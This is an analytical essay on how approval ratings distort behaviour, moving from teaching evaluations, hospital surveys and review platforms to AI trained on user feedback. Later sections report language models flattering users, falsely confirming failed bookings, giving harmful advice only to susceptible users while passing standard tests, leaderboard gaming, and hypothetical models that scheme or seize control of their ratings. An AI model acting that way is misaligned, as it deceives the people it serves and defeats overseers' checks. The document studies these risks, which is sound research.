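The best-known university case is from Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University. The university and its faculty association had discussed student ratings in pay and contract talks since 2003, and a formal grievance followed in 2009 (Farr, 2018, *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty*). In 2018 an arbitrator called the ratings "imperfect at best and biased and unreliable at worst" as a measure of teaching (Goldblatt Partners, 2018, *Should student evaluations be used in tenure and promotion?*).

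The headings of both these accounts overstate the ruling by saying that the arbitrator kept ratings out of tenure and promotion decisions. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey* (2018) quotes the arbitrator as saying that results "can continue to be used in tenure and promotion" as evidence of students' experience. Committees could not use them to judge how effective the teaching was. The university also had to replace averages with a count of each answer and drop question 15, on which tenure candidates had traditionally relied.

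The university has since gone further than the award required. As of 2026, Toronto Metropolitan University's *Course Operations Survey* has only five questions: whether feedback was timely, whether the handouts explained how the course would run, whether students were treated fairly, whether classes met on time, and whether the instructor was available as promised. Only the instructor receives the results. Instructors may include them in a tenure file, and committees are not allowed to penalize those who don't.

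These questions don't require students to judge things they can't see, but students have lost much of their influence under the reform. If they report that a lecturer keeps missing class, only the lecturer reads the report. Lecturers with good results also have more reason to put them in their files, so committees will tend to see flattering results.

The University of Oregon kept student feedback in its reviews but stopped collecting scores. Its senate voted for the change in April 2019, and the new surveys replaced course evaluations that autumn, according to the university's *Student Experience Surveys (SES)* (2019). Students now give written answers to questions about specific parts of the teaching, so a department can't rank its lecturers by average score. Students also answer a separate survey halfway through each course. Only the instructor sees the responses, and can still fix problems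 for the students who raised them.

The system was still developing in 2025. SERC (2025), a science-education centre at Carleton College, describes another survey in which instructors explain their teaching each term. Faculty had complained that reviewers relied too heavily on student comments without knowing the context.

Written answers take students longer than ticking boxes, and the Daily Emerald's *Student experience surveys give qualitative feedback on faculty teaching* reports that the University of Oregon has struggled to get responses. Comments also take reviewers longer to read than an average, and they can reflect as much prejudice as scores do.

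The University of Oregon tried its new surveys in hundreds of courses over five terms before introducing them campuswide, according to the university's *New student course surveys to start campuswide this fall*. The pilot could have shown whether lecturers graded more strictly, or their students did better in follow-on courses, once lecturers had no score to protect. It does not appear to have produced such a comparison, so the reform may have made reviews fairer without improving teaching.

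### Adding measures that raters don't control

The University of Southern California also reduced the role of student ratings in 2018 and turned to review by other teachers. The obstacle is time, and *Teaching Eval Shake-Up*, a news article from that period, calls ratings almost irresistibly easy by comparison. If two observers each visited two classes a year for every lecturer in a department of 30, and each visit took two hours including the write-up, the observers would spend a combined 240 hours a year.

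Colleagues can also misjudge how much students learn, and they have their own biases. Toronto Metropolitan University tells its committees to consider possible bias in peer assessments as well as in student surveys. Students' results in follow-on courses would be a better check, but the random-assignment studies needed large numbers of students to detect small differences between teachers, so a year or two of results would be too noisy to judge one lecturer.

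Where an organisation can measure quality, a small reward for it may be enough to offset the harm from a rating bonus. In the worked example, a doctor who earned 2 per rating point cut her quality effort from 1.00 to 0.80. If the hospital also pays her s for each unit of quality, her choice becomes

q = (1 + s − 0.2b) / 0.75

With b = 2, quality returns to 1.00 when s is only 0.15. But the hospital has to measure quality directly. If it rewards a rough proxy, such as the number of tests the doctor orders, she has an incentive to raise that measure instead.

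Reichheld's own addition, which he introduced in 2021, is "earned growth". It uses a company's accounts instead of its surveys:

earned growth = revenue kept from last year's customers + revenue from referred new customers − 100%

Both revenue figures are percentages of last year's total revenue. Suppose a company took in $100 million last year. This year its old customers spend $90 million, new customers referred by friends spend $18 million, and new customers won through advertising spend $12 million. Total revenue has grown by 20%, but earned growth is 90% + 18% − 100% = 8%.

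Employees can't raise earned growth by asking customers for a ten. However, the company usually has to ask new customers why they came, and staff could coach that answer too. The measure also works badly for credence goods, whose quality customers can't judge even after buying them. If a garage sells unnecessary repairs to customers who remain satisfied, its revenue from them rises, and so does its earned growth.

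Growth from loyal customers is also weak evidence that a business is sound. Reichheld cited First Republic Bank as an example of such growth, and the bank failed in 2023.

### Changing the service and watching the rating

A hospital that suspects its doctors of prescribing to please patients can try to reduce that prescribing without changing the survey. If satisfaction does not fall, doctors have less reason to fear refusing a prescription.

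According to Rood's *How a Quality Improvement Project Increased the Appropriateness of Antibiotic Prescribing*, Cleveland Clinic reviewed all children's video visits each month and added prompts to guide doctors' decisions about antibiotics. Appropriate prescribing rose from 69% to 97% in six months. This shows that doctors can change quickly, but Rood does not report ratings, so it is unclear whether patients accepted the change. The 2024 telemedicine study is more reassuring, since most patients who got no prescription still gave five stars.

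In *Assessment of Opioid Prescribing Practices Before and After Implementation*, Meisenberg, Grover and colleagues (2018) tracked satisfaction at a Maryland health system. Doctors saw how their opioid prescribing compared with their colleagues', and medical directors discussed the figures with them one to one. The health system also warned the public about opioids through local media and advised patients on other ways to treat pain.

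Over the next 16 months, the amount of opioid prescribed per visit fell by 58% across the system and by 49% in the emergency department. The share of emergency patients who rated their pain care 9 or 10 rose from 52% to 61%, and the number of patients who came back because of pain did not rise.

The campaign also addressed the mistaken belief that patients give higher ratings when they are prescribed more opioids. When doctors worried about their scores, its leaders showed them evidence that satisfaction after surgery did not depend on how much opioid medication patients took home.

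In October 2018, a hospital in New York made a similar cut, limiting patients to 20 opioid tablets after keyhole surgery on the hip. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) found that the average prescription fell by 56.5%, from the equivalent of 33 oxycodone tablets to about 15. The table compares these programmes with the emergency room at Marion General in Indiana.

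| Programme | Change in prescribing | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Clinic video visits | Appropriate antibiotic use up from 69% to 97% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Maryland emergency department | Opioids per visit down 49% | 52% gave 9 or 10 | 61% gave 9 or 10 |
| New York hip surgery | Opioids per patient down 56.5% | 4.78 out of 5 | 4.76 out of 5 |
| Marion General emergency room | Opioid prescribing rate halved | 58th percentile | 14th percentile |

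The hip study is weak evidence that satisfaction did not fall, because it had only 88 patients before the change and 25 after. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.24 points to a rise of 0.20. A fall of 0.24 points could move a hospital down many places in a national ranking.

The two emergency departments made cuts of similar size, but one department's rating rose while the other's ranking fell sharply. Maryland's public campaign may explain the difference, since patients who already know the risks of opioids may take a refusal better. But neither department had a comparison group, and the Marion General figures are ranks rather than scores.

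*Evaluation of Interventions to Reduce Opioid Prescribing* (Daoust, Paquet and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 63 studies of emergency departments, only one of which was a randomised trial. Two-thirds of the studies that measured how often doctors prescribed opioids found a significant drop, but the review found no data on patients' pain relief. A cut in prescribing could therefore leave some patients in more pain without the hospital noticing, particularly if it has also stopped asking patients about their pain.

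### Punishing people who game the score

The car rental company Enterprise judges its branches by the share of customers who say they were completely satisfied, and it dismisses employees for hiding unhappy customers. Harvard Business Review reports rumours that some branches changed a digit or two of an unhappy customer's phone number so that the survey call would fail. Enterprise calls this "speeding". Markey says staff came to trust the score after the company refined its methods and learned to prevent gaming, but he gives no figures.

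The threat of dismissal probably deters staff from recording wrong phone numbers more than it deters them from begging customers for good ratings. Begging is harder to detect because a quiet word at the counter leaves no record, whereas a branch with unusually many wrong numbers in its records will stand out.

Governments have also started to punish some fakery. The US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule in August 2024 that took effect that October. The rule bans fake reviews, including ones written by AI, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It also forbids companies to use threats to suppress bad reviews. Courts can impose fines of more than $50,000 for each violation. In December 2025 the commission sent warning letters to ten companies.

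The rule covers reviews on public websites, so it would not apply to the forged surveys in the Subaru case, which went privately to the car maker. A business may still ask for five stars as long as it offers nothing in return. The rule's effect on the accuracy of reviews will be hard to measure, because the most successful fakes look like honest reviews.

### Hiding reviews until both sides have written

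Airbnb guests and hosts review each other. A guest who could see the host's review first might retaliate for criticism or return praise. In 2014 the company tested hiding each review until both sides had submitted theirs or the review period had ended, using randomly chosen hosts. Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz published the results in 2021.

People wrote more reviews under the new system, perhaps because they were curious to read what the other side had written. They also retaliated less and returned fewer favours, and ratings fell slightly. This is good evidence that the old system had made reviews too kind. The change inconvenienced users little beyond a short wait.

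The delay protects guests from retaliation, but it doesn't stop them from giving five stars out of sympathy. On the freelance site, ratings rose even when freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given them. The more honest reviews on Airbnb also did not measurably help guests avoid bad hosts.

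## What has happened when AI systems were trained on user ratings

Most chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. An AI company can use these ratings to change the chatbot itself, whereas a hospital that shows doctors their ratings relies on the doctors to respond. In 2025, OpenAI added such ratings to the training of one model and withdrew the model within days because it flattered people.

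### From a rating to a change in the model

Companies have mostly trained chatbots on the judgments of paid raters, who follow written guidelines. Training on users' own ratings works in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers did this at Meta, where users of the company's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer. The researchers collected a million answers, some with hearts and some without, and trained a reward model to predict from the conversation whether an answer would get one. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so they chose the examples so that about one in 10 had one.

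A larger model then wrote four answers to the same prompt. If the reward model predicts that these answers have an 8%, 10%, 11% and 19% chance of getting a heart from the user, training makes the larger model more likely to write answers like the fourth. Over roughly 10,000 rounds of 128 examples each, the larger model starts to write more of whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not that helps the user.

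Companies rarely train on predicted approval alone. They also reward answers for being correct, helpful and safe, and have to decide how much weight to give each reward. Han's team also penalised the model for behaving too differently from its original version.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

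OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, on 2 May, said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

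OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good before the launch, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, despite the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

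The trial was a poor check on this change. OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the company was partly judging the update by the same kind of rating it had trained the model to raise. Users could have liked the new version because it was more useful or because it was more flattering.

The episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report testing a version without the new reward. In its first account, OpenAI also described these ratings as a regular part of training, so the update may only have changed how it used them.

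### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues isolated the effect of user ratings by training three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of the three and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
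|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to one extra heart for about every 3,600 answers. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37%, and for the moderate version it is 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent although one person can send many, so the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

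Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get one. As a result, the aggressive version also began closing conversations needlessly, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!". When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

These goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. If a goodbye doubled an answer's chance of getting a heart, the additional goodbyes would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the answers' tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

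Heart reactions generally correlated with helpfulness in Meta's data, but training the model harder to get them made its answers less helpful. Han and colleagues attributed this to a limited training budget, in which putting more weight on one reward leaves less room to improve on the others. Their reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to answers that rightly refused a request. A model could therefore increase its predicted heart reactions without becoming more accurate.

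According to the paper's introduction, training on hearts raised them by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The 28% came from the aggressive version, but the quoted phrase fits the moderate version better, and safety scores fell for both. The helpfulness score predicts what paid raters would prefer, so the experiment can't show whether users were worse off.

### Training on simulated users

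Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, because it would be unethical to train a chatbot on real people to see whether it learns to harm them. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and then collected new ones.

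In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. After training, the model often said that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drugs, theft or violence and gave high ratings if it encouraged them to give in. The model learned to do so within a few rounds. Few real people would reward such advice, so the researchers then had only 2% of users reward it, while the rest gave high ratings for sound advice. The trained model still encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else proper advice.

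The chatbot told the two groups apart using the background information it had about each user. The descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even when the researchers removed this hint and left other differences between the groups.

Such targeting is hard to catch. The model trained on ratings from users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Reading random conversations would reveal the targeting only if the company read enough of them. A reviewer who read 50 would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the susceptible group.

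The researchers tried two main repairs:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests.
- They had another AI model screen out harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, it stopped the false confirmations and taught the model to steer users away from booking, which the screening model was less likely to notice.

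The results depend on simulated users, whom the researchers set up to reward bad answers. They show what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough. They also found harmful behaviour after training Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

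Meta's experiment used real users and found much milder problems. But Han's team looked for changes mainly by reading sample answers and measuring their tone, and acknowledged that this could miss subtler changes. These methods would probably not have detected a model that treated one user in 50 differently.

### Ranking models by user votes

User ratings also influence which models get attention. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model a score, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

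*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. A developer could hide its poor scores even if every vote was honest, as a company can by surveying only its happy customers.

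To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. A company that published only the higher score would rank higher without having a better model.

With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so Meta may also have picked one that voters really preferred. Singh's team submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between.

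The paper is less clear about how much a developer could gain from testing many different versions. In one place it says that testing 10 would raise the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 would raise it by about 50. As the paper discloses, most of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. That is a reason to check their interpretation, but it doesn't account for the result for the identical copies.

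Developers can also train models to appeal to the site's voters. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts whose results closely track the site's rankings. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks, so some of the gain was specific to the kinds of prompts and answers found on the site. The companies whose models appeared most often could collect the most Arena data, and OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it.

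### Do users rate the most beneficial answers highest?

Training on ratings would do less harm if users gave low ratings to answers that were bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested whether users do this, using conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their values. Examples include conversations in which the chatbot confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy or writes every message the user sends to a romantic partner.

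In a week of conversations from December 2025, Anthropic found a severe risk of false beliefs in about one in 1,300. The rate was one in 2,100 for moral judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. The researchers then used an AI classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average.

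Users who seemed to have acted on the chatbot's advice, for instance by sending a message it wrote, gave fewer thumbs-up than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more than average. This looks like good evidence that people recognise some harms only later, and others not at all.

However, the method may have produced part of the pattern. The classifier often identified harmful actions from users' expressions of regret, and a user who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. It identified false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user would make. Ratings were also voluntary, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

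*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that randomly assigned 2,405 people to receive sycophantic or more critical answers about personal conflicts. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat.

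After the sycophantic chat, people were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where conviction rose by 62% and 43% and willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. People still rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. In a preprint of the work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the difference in rated quality was 9% in both the live chats and the one imagined-dispute experiment it covers.

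The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because outsiders had at least judged who was at fault. In the live chats, some people may have been right not to apologise. The experiments compared two kinds of AI answer with each other, so part of the gap may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that people give higher ratings to answers that side with them, even when most outsiders would not.

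Cheng's team also found that 11 widely used models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. This doesn't show that user ratings made the models sycophantic, because the team did not vary how the models were trained.

The best evidence in education compares practice with later performance rather than with ratings. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, it ran in about 50 classrooms, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions for each year group. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version designed to protect learning, and the rest had only their books and notes.

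Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse once they had to work alone. The other version used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. It raised practice scores by 127% and largely eliminated the later loss. Pupils who judged either chatbot by their practice results would have been pleased with it, but only the ordinary one left pupils clearly worse off. Training a chatbot on ratings collected during practice would therefore risk rewarding it for doing pupils' work for them.

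### What companies do with the ratings now

Companies still use user ratings as one of several signals when developing chatbots. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to training, alongside examples that AI models generate from written principles. Those principles can penalise flattery even when users like it.

A reward model trained on more than users' approval may not favour the harmful answers that users rate highly. Sharma's team tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to score them. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger set did not much change the share of disempowering answers. The AI grader that classified the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest increase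 or decrease.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if user trials looked good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Han and colleagues recommend checking predicted heart reactions before releasing a model, but only alongside separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

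In their experiment, a model could make up for a less helpful answer by earning more predicted hearts. They also propose changing the training to count hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. This should discourage needless goodbyes while still allowing a friendly one at the end of a conversation. They had not tested this change.

OpenAI's other remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help when people come to regret an answer, as some Claude users did after sending messages it had written. It would help less when users keep a false belief and remain grateful for it. Measuring satisfaction by whether people return could reward flattery, because Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the model that had told them they were right.

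## How far the human cases carry over to AI

Some writers on AI safety cite hospitals as a warning about systems trained on approval. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) lists "hospitals optimizing satisfaction metrics instead of diagnostic accuracy" among institutions that drift from their mission, and proposes that AI systems trained on human preferences may do the same. The research on hospitals doesn't show drift on any large scale, so the analogy is only as good as the separate claims behind it:

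1. Raters often cannot judge the target.
2. Pleasing raters is sometimes cheaper than serving them.
3. Rewarding ratings makes providers put more effort into pleasing.
4. AI training meets the same conditions, with stronger pressure.

In the human cases, there is strong evidence that raters misjudge quality, fairly good evidence that pleasing them can take little effort, and weak evidence that tying rewards to ratings makes the service worse.

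John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) make the most general version of the argument in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. Their examples include colonial Hanoi, where officials paid for rat tails and residents began to farm rats, and drug addiction, where a drug triggers the signal the brain uses to estimate value. The addiction example shows that a proxy can fail without anyone meaning to cheat. In their account, pressure towards failure arises whenever the score has consequences and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. They add that other forces may hold this pressure back, so failure isn't guaranteed.

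### What raters can judge

Studies using several independent methods show that raters' judgment has limits. Harvard students felt they had learned less in the physics classes that taught them more, and ratings of university teachers barely predict exam results. But patients who are harmed in hospital do give lower scores, and school pupils can recognise teaching that raises the same year's test results.

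Like patients, students and customers, chatbot users can probably judge some of the answers they get but not others. They can run a computer program they asked for, but they can't check an answer about whether a mole looks dangerous. Ratings from programmers could therefore improve a model while ratings from worried patients made it worse. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which tests models in simulated emergency-care visits, suggests but does not establish that training for user satisfaction may favour breaches of medical guidelines when patients want something the evidence doesn't support.

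Human raters whose judgments are used to train AI have similar weaknesses. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

### What pleasing costs

A telemedicine doctor who prescribes an antibiotic finishes slightly sooner and tends to get a better rating. A professor who gives higher grades spends no extra time on them, and the effects of the Wellesley policy suggest that students give better ratings in return. These cases are fairly good evidence that providers can sometimes please people without spending more time. Providers also have other ways to please, since paediatricians in the telemedicine study earned higher ratings than other doctors while prescribing fewer antibiotics.

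In the worked example, pleasing patients left less time for good medicine in a 15-minute appointment. A chatbot's constraints are different, because a flattering answer and an honest one take about the same amount of computing. But one answer cannot both confirm a false belief and correct it, so pleasing the user conflicts sharply with serving them in some conversations and hardly at all in others. A model trained for approval could be better than its predecessor in most conversations but worse in those where the user is wrong, and an average score might hide the decline.

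### Whether rewards change behaviour

No study has randomly assigned some doctors or teachers to a reward for ratings and then measured the quality of their work. Tying Medicare payments to survey scores seems to have changed the scores little, and care seems to have improved when Utah's health system published its doctors' ratings. Car dealers clearly respond to bonuses by begging customers for top scores, but this doesn't make the cars worse. Some doctors say that ratings influence their prescribing, but nobody has measured how much.

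The human evidence is weakest on whether giving approval more weight makes quality worse, but AI researchers have tested this directly. Meta's experiment varied the weight on users' predicted heart reactions, and a heavier weight produced warmer but less helpful answers. Doctors can ignore a low score, whereas training changes a model in response to its scores. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) argues that Goodhart's law is especially relevant to AI because training a neural network consists of treating a measure as the target.

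Experiments on chatbots are a better guide than studies of hospitals to how chatbots respond to rewards. The human cases are more useful as evidence about raters, because the same people who rate doctors and lecturers also rate chatbots.

### How training strengthens the pressure

A doctor learns slowly from ratings. At Included Health, visits with an antibiotic and visits with no prescription differ by about five percentage points in five-star ratings. A doctor there would need about 260 rated visits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. An AI company with half a million rated answers of each kind could detect a gap of about 0.12 percentage points.

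Training can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to raise a predicted rating while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. In the standard theory, the fully trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β)

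A small β means that the model follows the reward closely, and a large one means that it stays near its original behaviour. Suppose raters see one answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it, and 55% of them prefer the agreeing answer. The usual reward model converts this into a reward gap of ln(55/45), or 0.20. If the original model agreed half the time, training changes its behaviour as follows:

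| β | Model agrees, if 55% of raters prefer agreement | Model agrees, if 55% prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites work by Shapira and Benade showing that whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on the bias in the comparison data. If raters preferred correction even slightly, the same training would make the model less sycophantic. Real training also includes other rewards and may stop well short of the theoretical result.

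Selecting for high scores adds to the pressure on a metric. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) simulates agents who divide their effort between a score and the real goal. Fiercer competition widened the gap between the two. It discouraged the agents who cared most about the goal and replaced losing agents with imitators of the winners. A company that tests many versions of a model and keeps the best-rated one selects in a similar way.

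A model can also tailor its answers to each user. Good doctors do this too, but if a doctor told every patient something different, colleagues who read the notes would eventually question it. In an experiment with simulated users, researchers trained a model that gave harmful advice only to the 2% of users who rewarded that advice.

### Checks on doctors and on models

A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose her licence, face a lawsuit or feel ashamed. In the worked example, when there was no bonus, the doctor diagnosed carefully only because she cared about quality. A model has no licence to lose, and it has nothing like a conscience unless training gives it one. Developers try to do this by rewarding accuracy and harmlessness as well as approval.

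AI developers also have powers that hospital managers lack. They can pay doctors to grade medical answers, run the programs a model writes, and test a new version on thousands of prompts before any user sees it. After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI restored the old version within days. A hospital can't restore a surgeon's earlier habits in the same way. But a bad update to a popular chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people, far more than one careless doctor will ever treat.

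Replacing users with other graders doesn't always remove the bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines training with automated graders, which could make the model agree more when the graders' instructions described supportiveness or courtesy as validation and avoiding conflict.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures at once, adding written accounts, and involving the people a system affects. One of their cases shows why several measures help. English hospitals had a target for emergency department waiting times, and official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours. A patient survey put the figure at 69%. Some hospitals had made patients wait in ambulances or turned stretchers into "beds" by putting them in hallways. Patients' reports were useful as a check on a different measure that hospitals were under pressure to improve.

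A developer could likewise keep some measures out of training and use them only to decide whether to release a model. The measures used in training are harder to diversify, because the developer has to combine them into a reward. John and colleagues explain that any system that ranks its options consistently behaves as if it were using one number, however many measures it combines.

They also expect proxies to fail less when the organisation that sets them is itself under pressure. A company whose chatbot misled people might lose customers to a more honest rival. But customers choose a chatbot partly on the same impressions that shape their ratings, so competition is a weak check on answers they can't judge.

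### Arguments about catastrophe

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a gradual disaster. It is much easier to measure whether people have been persuaded, or report being satisfied with their lives, than whether they have been helped to find out what is true or to live well. Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to amplify this bias because it can try a vast number of strategies for reaching them. People would correct flawed measures for a while, until the system became too complex for them to fix through reasoning. Police forces might then reduce complaints by suppressing them.

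In a comment under the post, Christiano considers a system that does whatever people would rate as acceptable if they saw the results on video. He thinks it could probably avoid killing people, but the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. His median forecast, though, is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman replies that intermediate outcomes are unstable, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to reverse the manipulation, while people who could no longer do so would go on to lose nearly all control.

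Ajeya Cotra describes a more sudden disaster in *Without specific countermeasures*. A company trains a very capable model on human ratings, takes only basic precautions against a takeover and doesn't pause. The model can predict how its raters will react, so it learns to hide unwelcome truths and exploit their biases, much as a barista can earn more tips by being more charming. Cotra grants that students, employees and politicians do this all the time without putting the world in imminent danger. She worries that once many copies of the model are acting in the world and people can no longer follow what they do, the surest way to get high ratings might be to seize control of the ratings.

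The forged surveys alleged in the Subaru lawsuit would be a small human version of Cotra's scenario. Subaru could trace the answers and sue, so the alleged scheme never threatened the company's control. Cotra's scenario requires a system that its supervisors can't stop, and studies of patient satisfaction provide no evidence about whether such a system will exist.

High ratings also can't show why a model behaves well. Cotra's earlier essay, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, distinguishes "saints", which care about what people really want, from "sycophants", which want only approval, and "schemers", which please people while pursuing aims of their own. All three could behave identically during training.

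Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would also apply to corporations, which can do things no individual can, seek power, and have goals that don't match human welfare. Corporations cause real problems, but people have mostly kept those problems under control. Grace also argues that imperfect goals aren't enough for disaster, since people's values differ from one another too. Nobody knows how close an AI system's goals need to be to human values to avoid disaster.

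One can answer that the people in corporations restrain them, or that corporations aren't clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace replies that the argument about AI must then rely on those differences explicitly. This is fair, and some of the differences apply here. Nurses at a hospital with a bad incentive can refuse to follow it, while a model trained on the same incentive may have no inclination to refuse.

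*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* responds that governments are the better comparison because the greatest risks should come from the most powerful systems. Their record is less reassuring, since they have fought world wars and built nuclear arsenals. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but sees no good case that it is overwhelmingly likely.

### What modest harm in human institutions implies

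Where studies suggest that pursuing ratings harms quality, the harm is mostly modest. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer a way to compare such losses with disasters. Their baseline is what would happen if nobody deployed the AI system. Any result worse than that is harmful, but it may be as minor as a robot knocking over a vase. They therefore add a second, usually much lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The further a system pushes results from the baseline towards that point, the more catastrophic its performance.

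The worked example shows why modest harm from weak rewards is little evidence of how much harm strong rewards would do. The table compares patients who notice little of a doctor's quality (w = 0.3) with patients who notice more (w = 0.6).

| Payment per rating point | Quality if patients notice little | Quality if patients notice more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
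| 5 | 0 | 2.00 |

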